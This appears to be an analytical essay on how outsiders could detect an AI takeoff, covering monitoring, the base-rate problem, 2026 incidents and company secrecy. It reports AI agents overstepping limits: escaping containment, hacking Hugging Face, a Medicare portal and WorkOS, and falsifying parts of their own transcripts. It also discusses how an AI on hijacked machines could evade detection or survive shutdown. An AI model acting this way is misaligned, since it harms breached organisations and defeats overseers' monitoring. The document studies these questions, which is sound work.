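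Douillard and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, trained small language models on eight groups of machines that exchanged corrections 500 times less often than usual, with no loss of quality. A year later, the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents.

The INTELLECT-1 training run used at most 112 H100 chips at a time. Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s, about 10,000 times as much. A network 100 times larger than INTELLECT-1's would still have only about 1% of that capacity.

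Slow connections remain a barrier for the largest models. With one exchange every 500 steps, the trillion-parameter model would spend an average of 800 seconds per step on communication over the home connection, but only 0.16 seconds over the data-centre link. A developer could therefore spread a training run over several data centres with little delay, whereas millions of home computers would spend nearly all their time waiting. Analysts could still look for each data centre's building and cooling equipment.

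Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and learning which attempts succeed, is easier to spread over many computers. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, and the machines that make them need a new copy of the model from time to time and mostly send back text. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025. If software progress comes to depend more on this kind of training, more of the work could move to scattered rented servers.

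### Would anyone notice an AI on hijacked machines?

Long before AI agents could break into computers, people on internet forums argued about whether an AI that had taken over other people's machines could stay hidden. Some were confident that humans would notice it and shut it down, by bombing the hardware if necessary. They reasoned that if network operators cooperate, they can trace data toward its source by following the connection back one machine at a time. The speed of light also limits how far away the source of a quick reply can be.

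Skeptics of network tracing argued that anonymity networks such as Tor send traffic through a chain of relay machines, many of which keep no logs, and that one such relay can be enough to stop a trace. They added that criminal software already runs on a great many computers, so an AI that resembled it would get no special attention even if it were visible. Defenders of tracing replied that an investigator who can watch enough of the network can match traffic by its timing, and that the people who run the relays would help if they were frightened enough.

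Much of this dispute depends on whether anyone already suspects an AI. If many network operators searched at once, they would probably find a lot, but they won't do that for what looks like ordinary malware. The first alert therefore has to come from routine monitoring, which covers an enormous number of harmless programs.

One sceptic in the forum raised a different objection, which still holds up. Stolen computers are useful to an AI only if it can divide its work among them and they add enough to justify the risk of discovery. An AI that already had access to its developer's chips would gain little computing power from a million laptops, though it might want them for another reason, such as surviving an attempt to switch it off.

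### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a monitoring system checks a million workloads, 10 of which are AI systems doing secret research. It catches 99% of true cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These figures are all assumed, and they are optimistic.

| | Workloads | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10 | about 10 |
| Harmless workloads | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
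| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,010 |

Only about 1% of the alerts are real. The monitor is accurate, but harmless workloads outnumber true cases by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than real ones (the base-rate problem). If an investigator needed half a day per alert, checking them all would take one person about two years of work.

A second test can greatly reduce the number of false alerts. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, about one false alert would remain alongside the 10 real ones. In practice the errors are usually related. A company that launches a popular product will have both unusually busy chips and unusual network traffic, so both tests will wrongly flag it.

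Nobody knows what share of secret AI research projects a network monitor would detect. Measuring this would require many confirmed cases, and there are none. Detection rates for intrusions are easier to measure because security teams have decades of examples.

### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, which gives some idea of how well monitoring works in practice.

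| Event | First notice | Attribution | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, in the week of 16 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, 11 August | OpenAI, which told the government on 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | By 30 July | Anthropic, by 30 July | 30 July |
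| WorkOS, from 25 October | A WorkOS employee, 30 October | A security researcher who came forward afterwards | Press reports in November |

Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly, which its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits to a system that uses a language model to sort through security alerts and look for connections between them. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what would normally take days. It correctly concluded that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack, but it couldn't tell which model was responsible, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody can download.

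OpenAI had much better evidence but took longer to understand it. Around 26 May, according to its technical report of 26 August, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue. On 5 July, after another alert, they found that agents had gained administrator rights over a piece of internal software. They took the software offline, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't realise what the message board meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

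The 27 June alert was correct, and people investigated it promptly. They dismissed it because odd network activity during a hacking test usually has a harmless explanation. Staff who work through hundreds of false alerts learn to expect the next one to be false, so the base-rate problem can lead them to dismiss a real incident even when the monitor detects it.

OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face only after a further alert on 19 July. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys in files the agents had saved, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same keys after its own investigation, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing what each had found, and did not need the network tracing that the forum writers had imagined.

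iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted. That fits OpenAI's own dates for the attack itself. OpenAI (2026) did write on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of what the agents did on its own systems but leaves out how late it made the connection.

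Other companies had hosted parts of the attack. The agents stored data in a user's account at one service, which OpenAI doesn't name, and ran code through a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. Modal says nobody compromised its platform. The agents had misused one customer's application, so Modal, which could see only part of the attack, had no breach of its own platform to detect.

The fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts of what each agent did and how it reasoned. They found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face had only its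 own logs, which showed that it faced a swarm but not how the agents had organised themselves.

Even this inside view was incomplete. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent had falsified small parts of the record. They were not tasked with examining OpenAI's own investigation, so the only account of when OpenAI staff noticed things is the company's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An owner can't fully trust its own monitoring if an AI system may have had access to it.

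### Quiet intrusions and long delays

In the Australian case, the government didn't notice when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent read internal files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the breach.

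OpenAI also missed it for almost eight weeks. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, during a review of misbehaviour by the company's models. The review covered billions of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. At the false-alarm rate assumed above, every billion runs would produce a million false alerts.

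OpenAI took 30 days after the discovery to tell the agency that runs the portal. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. The public heard on 24 September, 14 days after the email and 98 days after the breach. OpenAI had not noticed the breach for the first 54 of those days.

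A security tool that a lone researcher had been testing attacked WorkOS, a software company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system five days after the first confirmed access. By then the tool had finished copying customer data. WorkOS learned whose tool it was when the researcher came forward, and an outside firm helped it check the technical evidence.

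The owners of the machines were best at detecting agents that generated a lot of activity. The intruders at Hugging Face took thousands of actions, and the one at WorkOS copied large amounts of data. By contrast, the agent on the Medicare portal read some files on a site built to answer questions from the public. An AI system trying to stay unnoticed would presumably behave more like the Medicare agent, although none of these agents seems to have been trying to hide permanently.

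Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, so the earliest breach went undisclosed for at least three months.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that by 1 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some may have noticed the activity before OpenAI contacted them, but they would have had trouble identifying whose agents were responsible.

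Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against rogue AI agents, has collected 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. The true median is probably longer, because the collection can't include undisclosed cases. Only 12% of the disclosures named the exact model and version. Hal Lonas, an executive at an identity-checking company, complained that 70 days "might as well be two years". If AI were progressing at ten times today's pace, 70 days would bring about as much progress as two years do now.

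### Why noticing an intrusion differs from noticing a takeoff

When someone breaks into a computer, its owner hasn't agreed to the activity and has a reason to look for it and report it. When a company sets AI systems to work on AI research, it owns or rents the computers and has approved the work. Security monitoring would have no grounds for an alert, even if the research were going ten times faster than before.

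Establishing onset also requires different evidence from establishing an intrusion. Hugging Face had to show that someone had reached certain files without permission. An outsider trying to establish onset would need AI's share of the research and the pace of progress, the two figures that Chan and colleagues want companies to report, and logs from a break-in contain neither.

The number of intrusions is also a weak indicator of how close a takeoff is. It can rise because models have become more capable, but also because companies are running more agents or containing them badly. It can also rise because somebody has started to look, as it did when OpenAI went back through billions of old runs. The WorkOS case needed only one researcher and a badly contained tool. A company that contained its agents well could go through an entire takeoff without any intrusions.

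Still, an intrusion can reveal a model that outsiders didn't know existed. When OpenAI explained the attack on 21 July, it disclosed that one of the two models involved was unreleased and "even more capable" than the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. It later said the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Without the attack, the public might not have heard of it for months, if ever. Outsiders learned that it was more capable than the public model and roughly what it could do to a network, but not how much it was helping OpenAI build the next one.

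If an AI system did its research on machines outside its operator's control, the owner of one of those machines might find training code or experimental results, which would be much stronger evidence of that research than a stolen password. But one machine would hold only a fragment of the work. To learn whether the research was speeding up, investigators would have to find many of the other machines and compare what was on them over weeks or months, while the AI system could keep working from any they had missed.

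## What released models and inside measurements reveal

Most outsiders judge AI progress by the models they can use or test. But developers keep some of their newest models private, such as the research prototype that came to light after the attack on Hugging Face, so even perfect tests of every public model would give an out-of-date picture. In the autumn of 2026, METR compared Anthropic's public models with its unreleased ones, which gave outsiders their best evidence so far of how much they had been missing.

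### How the release gap hides acceleration

The release gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. It depends on how long the developer waits before releasing a model and how fast its models improve in the meantime. A three-month delay hides three months of progress at the old pace, but six months' worth if the pace doubles and thirty months' worth if it increases tenfold. To hide only three months' worth at the tenfold pace, the developer would have to release each model within about nine days. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, also warns that a fixed delay hides more as progress speeds up, and he expects the delay itself to grow.

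If the delay stays the same, outsiders will see an acceleration late but at its true size. A changing delay distorts the pace itself. Let *C(t)* be the capability of the best internal model at time *t*, and *D* the delay. The best public model is as capable as the internal one was *D* earlier, so public capability *P* improves at the rate

dP/dt = (1 − dD/dt) × C′(t − D)

where C′ is the internal pace. Suppose the internal pace doubles while the delay grows by half a month every month. Then the visible pace is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1, and the public models go on improving exactly as fast as before. If the delay started at three months, it would reach nine after a year and conceal eighteen months' worth of progress at the old pace.

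Outsiders could also make the opposite error and mistake a shorter release delay for the start of a takeoff. If a developer with steady progress cut its delay from six months to three over a three-month period, its public models would improve at twice the true pace during that period.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and redacted most of the evidence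 METR found most informative.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because the index combines many benchmarks, analysts can compare models even when older tests are too easy for the newest ones. METR compared the growth of these scores before and after October 2025.

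| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same ratio under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The ratio with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of Anthropic's pace in October 2026, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
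| Share of the current acceleration that is due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had earlier made in two. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of analysis. Other choices give ratios as low as 1.1, which is well below the 95% interval and would mean that Anthropic had hardly accelerated at all.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, the others' inflated scores could exaggerate the field's earlier pace, and 1.4 would be too low.

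METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Computing power may still have contributed a great deal to Anthropic's progress, but it did so before October 2025 as well, so something else must explain why progress sped up.

METR guesses that AI explains most of the increase in the company's pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would be about 1.2 without AI. METR calls this share substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly assisted people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". These observations are consistent with both the early stage of a takeoff and a lasting gain from better tools.

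METR also looked for limits on further progress and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would become a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. This finding bears on whether a shortage of experiments would stop an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle with public data. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in the result.

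### What the unreleased models added

The three newest models in METR's data had no public names. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022, so keeping models back is not new.

Before METR's report, the best public figure for Anthropic's acceleration was 1.7 times, from the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

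The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The unreleased models mattered more because they continued the faster trend, so the acceleration could no longer be explained as a single jump at Claude Mythos. An outsider looking for the start of a takeoff needs to know whether gains continue, because a lucky discovery could cause a single jump, while a feedback loop should keep producing gains.

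Even someone with all the scores can't detect a change of pace immediately. Suppose a company's models used to gain one index point a month and now gain two, and that a typical model's score lies three points above or below the trend. After three months, the newest model will be three points above the old trend, which is within the usual scatter. After nine months, it will be nine points above, which chance no longer explains well. An outsider who sees each model three months late will need a year to see the same gap.

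Informed outsiders had underestimated the acceleration. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Several forecasters moved their predictions earlier after reading the report. Zvi thinks they should have done so sooner, because the companies had been saying much the same thing for months. But the companies had products and shares to sell, and until METR's visit nobody outside could compare their claims with internal data.

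### How large the gap has been

In *If it's not safe for the public* (24 November), Brinton used a chart from METR's report to estimate Anthropic's release gap. He compared the company's best internal and public models on each day from late February to late September and found an average difference of about 5 AECI points. The estimate is 5.4 points after allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable model, and 4.5 by another method.

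The effect of five points on AI research productivity is hard to estimate. If each point raises it by about 9%, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated for points on Epoch AI's index, five would raise it by about 54%. An outsider who judged AI's usefulness to researchers from the best public model would then underestimate those researchers' productivity by about a third.

The estimate has several other limits. It covers one company for seven months. METR's chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, but the people who trained the model may have used it earlier, so the real gap may have been larger. The estimate is also an average, so it doesn't show how wide the gap gets just before a release, when it is widest. Zvi reports in *AI #194* that Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may be different now.

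The gap in points between a company's internal and released models can stay steady even as the company changes how long it waits to release them. When the pace of progress doubles, models gain five points in half the time, so a five-point gap stays constant only if the delay halves. Outsiders need both the gap in points and the delay in days to tell whether a company is becoming more secretive.

Knowing when a developer's staff first used a model can also change how a sudden jump looks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used published scores to analyse the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later. The essay converts the rise in index score into about 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, which would take the horizon from about 12 hours to 87. But Anthropic's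 staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview in late February, the same month that Opus 4.6 came out. The two months between announcements are therefore a poor measure of how long the improvement took.

Outsiders may see less of what a released model can do than the company's employees do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, says AI companies can use something like 10,000 times more computing power with their models than ordinary users can. The figure is rough, but the difference matters for research, where a company can run thousands of copies or have one copy attempt a problem many times. A tester with a normal budget would underestimate what the company gets from the same model.

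### Reasons to doubt the doubling

AECI consists largely of tasks that a computer can grade, and AI may be improving faster at these than at messier work, such as choosing a promising research direction. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more benchmarks, which makes their progress harder to measure. AECI could instead understate progress, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

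The headline figure is the ratio of Anthropic's recent pace of improvement to its earlier pace, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the recent scores. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% faster than its measured pace in those years, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. At 36% faster, it falls to 1.4, the same as the figure for all developers.

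Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates of how much AI helps them. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure for an earlier Mythos model was 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* found that figure hard to interpret without knowing the exact question or how long people had spent answering it.

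METR considers the October polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its wording, and cited its own research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Staff could honestly answer 12 even if their company had only about doubled its pace. Suppose half the time from idea to result is spent waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half, the staff's own work, 12 times faster. The whole process then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54% of the original time, which makes it about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI made the staff's half instantaneous, the process would be only twice as fast. The even split is an assumption, but the example shows why the staff's answers can grow without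 similar growth in the pace of research.

### Why insiders disagreed

METR's team disagreed about what the evidence meant, even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that the pace had about doubled.

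The disagreement came partly from people's prior beliefs. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's reasons for finding a large acceleration surprising. Research gets harder as it advances, and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Unless computing power grew faster than before, doubling the pace would have required remarkable growth in other inputs. Someone who finds that implausible will look harder for a flaw in the benchmark than someone who expected AI to supply the extra research effort.

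Better records would not fully settle how much of the acceleration AI caused, because nobody can observe the same company without AI. Suppose a company doubles both its research staff and its pace in a year when it also adopts AI agents. In Chan and colleagues' equation, doubling research labour multiplies progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, the new staff could account for the whole doubling. If λ is 0.5, they account for a factor of 1.41, which leaves another factor of 1.41 for AI. Two analysts with the same company records can therefore reach different estimates of AI's share if they assume different values of λ.

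The delay between research and its effect on models also makes AI's contribution harder to measure. An improvement in late 2025 may have come from research that people finished before AI was much help, while research that AI speeds up now may not affect a model for months. An analyst who compares AI use and benchmark scores from the same month could credit AI for earlier human work and miss its contribution to the next model.

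Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted the general conclusion. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic had already described its pace in an August risk report, whose public and private versions would have given readers different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

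"Not yet 2" and "about 2" both fairly describe 1.97, but a reader who saw only "not yet 2" would probably imagine a lower number. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

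Anthropic publishes a separate R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude rates research could affect the estimate.

The index also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude took over 26% of the work, freed all the human time that work used to need and did nothing else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with research that people lead, but the index doesn't measure that help. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi also quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027 and that research will perhaps be almost fully automated by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes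 that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first ones, but they may well be the hardest.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled person would need a few days to complete. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. These figures describe what the system can do and how much help it needs, but outsiders can't use them to determine how much faster OpenAI is developing its next model.

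In November OpenAI published another measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. Zvi says in *AI #196* that the company asked other developers to do the same and suggested using the results to manage the pace of AI development. A base model is one that has finished the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

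Perplexity changes smoothly and doesn't depend on a set of exam questions that may become too easy for models. But it leaves out reinforcement learning and other work done after pretraining, which have produced much of the recent progress. Companies' results would also be comparable only if they tested their models on the same text and corrected for the different ways they divide it into tokens.

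Outsiders can check revenue more easily than any of these measures, but it is a poor sign of faster research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. The combined rate would rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic grew any faster than before, because OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, which made Anthropic a larger part of the total.

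### Which measures could reveal onset

The published measures cover only parts of what Chan and colleagues want companies to report:

| Measure | What it tracks | Latest figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's comparison of AECI scores | Pace of improvement | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | A direct measurement of the cause |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Share of research that Claude leads | 26% in August | Effect on the pace |
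| OpenAI's research intern | Length and type of task AI can do | Tasks of a few days, in September | How much the tasks speed up research |
| OpenAI's perplexity series | Quality of base models | Published in November | Later training, and AI's part in the gains |
| Anthropic's staff polls | Perceived individual productivity | About 12 times in October | A reliable link to the company's output |

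The measurements make a stronger case together than any one does alone. If AI's share of research rises and progress speeds up soon afterwards, without faster growth in computing power, AI is a likely cause. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern, though they don't establish that a takeoff has begun.

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a 15% gain in research productivity per index point, is a rough test for the onset of takeoff. A company could measure the gain from each new model by giving some research teams the old model and similar teams the new one, with equal computing power, and comparing their results over several months.

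Suppose the company found gains of 9%, 12% and 16% per point for three successive models. The last gain would be above the threshold, though a sensible observer would want to see another model and check that research had not become harder. If the gains were 9%, 8% and 6%, the company might still be improving its models faster than before, but the feedback would be weakening. The polls and the automation index could rise in both cases.

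Such experiments would be expensive, and a company in a hurry might not want half its test group to use an old model. The threshold also comes from a simple model and depends on uncertain estimates of how quickly research gets harder. Still, such a series would be much closer to Burtsev's criterion for self-amplification than anything the companies have published.

### Scientific discoveries as evidence

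Outsiders can learn about an unreleased model from its published discoveries. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that the public could not use. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

In November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi treats the result as settled and says Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If Lean's checker accepts the proof, mathematicians don't have to read every line, but they do have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture and that the proof doesn't assume anything it shouldn't.

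A correct proof that solves a famous open problem is strong evidence of ability, because the AI can't have copied the answer from a textbook. It sets a minimum for what a company's AI can do, which a benchmark with a maximum score can't always provide. To judge the release gap from it, an outsider would also need to know which model produced the proof, how much computing power it used and how much the human mathematician contributed. The same result could come from a much better model or from a familiar one run with a great deal of computing power.

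The number of discoveries a company publishes doesn't show how quickly its model made them or how often it succeeded. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts together, but the model may have written them over many months. Its success rate would be 72% if it had tried 1,000 problems, but only 7% if it had tried 10,000. Companies also choose which results to publish and have every reason to choose the impressive ones. A dated list of all attempts, with the computing power spent on each, would let outsiders see whether the model was getting better or OpenAI was just running it more.

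Results are also easier to check in mathematics than in AI research. A computer can check a Lean proof quickly, so an AI system can try many approaches and immediately learn whether each one worked. Someone developing a new training method may have to wait weeks for a result, which may not hold for a larger model. A company could therefore have AI that excels at mathematics long before its AI could sustain an acceleration in AI research. Some of the mathematics might lead to better algorithms, but outsiders would need to see those algorithms at work in a later model.

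Other discoveries may be too dangerous to publish, and outsiders may first learn of them from the precautions people take. Zvi's *AI #197* describes two joint statements on cryptography. American cybersecurity agencies issued one about recent advances in the field. In the other, the US government and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Warnings from such a group suggest that something important has changed, but they don't show whether an unreleased AI model made the advances. Zvi was still waiting for the situation to become clearer.

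## Whether a company could keep a takeoff secret

Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from companies that chose to share it. Anthropic gave METR access, and OpenAI published its mathematical results. A company that wanted to hide a takeoff could choose to do neither, and outsiders would then depend on leaks, spies and guesswork.

### Secrecy from the public, from rivals and from states

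A company could keep a takeoff secret most easily from the public, because people soon forget a rumour that nobody confirms. Rivals are harder to fool because they hire one another's researchers and can understand technical hints that would mean nothing to most newspaper readers. A foreign state can recruit an employee or break into the company's computers, and it has good reason not to tell anyone what it finds.

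A company can therefore keep a takeoff secret from some groups after others have found out. A researcher who changes jobs might alert a competitor months before the public hears anything. A foreign intelligence service might know even earlier, without the company realizing it. The company could also tell its own government in confidence and hide the takeoff from everyone else.

It also matters which facts the company hides, because a rival would most want to know the method, while a government worried about a takeoff would most want to know how fast AI is progressing. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and said it had no plans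 to release the model. The public therefore knew that the model existed, but rivals did not learn how to build it.

### How few people would need to know

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in detail that a company could hide an intelligence explosion for the few months it might last. The post treats this as somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about. The argument has four premises: AI workers reduce the number of people who must know, sales of weaker products and private capital can pay for the work, the data centres already exist, and the public may dismiss an employee's warning as hype.

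The first premise rests on a comparison with a secret weapons project in North Korea. The project's leaders could lock researchers in for years, interrogate them, record their conversations and feed them false news. Such measures are cruel and expensive, and they make people work badly. With AI workers they would cost very little, since a company can erase an AI system's memory and store everything it reads and writes. A handful of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move other staff to unrelated projects, to avoid a wave of departures that would attract attention, and use AI to watch for anyone preparing to talk.

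The more people know a secret, the harder it is to keep. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any given month, a secret shared by 1,000 people has almost no chance of lasting a year. The chance is about 55% with 50 people and 89% with ten. The leak rate here is invented, and staff would be far more likely to leak if they thought the project was dangerous.

This premise is strongest late in a takeoff, when AI does nearly all the research. Around onset, people still direct the work, and many of them can see it speeding up. At Anthropic, where METR found that AI mostly assisted people, staff answered Slack polls about how much faster it made them. A company would have to limit how many people could see the research before there was much to hide, or persuade many people to keep quiet about what they had already seen. One reviewer of the post also doubted that a company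 could reorganise itself so drastically against its employees' wishes. The author accepted the point but gave it little weight if senior leaders were determined.

Events in 2026 have weakened the claim that AI workers keep secrets well. The author wrote that AI systems could not leave their workplace, but OpenAI's agents later escaped theirs and attacked Hugging Face. The public learned of an unreleased model as a result. An AI workforce is less likely than a human one to leak a project to a journalist, but it can expose the project by accident.

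### Paying for the work

Most AI companies have sought publicity partly because they needed money from investors, who like growing revenue and large numbers of users. The post's guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have financed projects of that size. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money, the Gorgon gas project in Australia cost about $54 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025.

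These examples show that private investors can supply enough money, but investors in the Channel Tunnel knew what they were funding. A company that raised $50 billion for a secret takeoff would have to tell investors something, which would let more people in on the secret, or ask them to trust it without an explanation. American securities law also constrains listed companies, which now include Anthropic. It doesn't require them to announce every important fact immediately, but it forbids statements that mislead investors by leaving one out.

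Selling weaker products is a more plausible way to fund a secret takeoff, because products can be useful to customers without the company's best internal model. The company could also sell limited access to a few firms that profit greatly from better analysis, such as quantitative traders, or compete with those firms itself.

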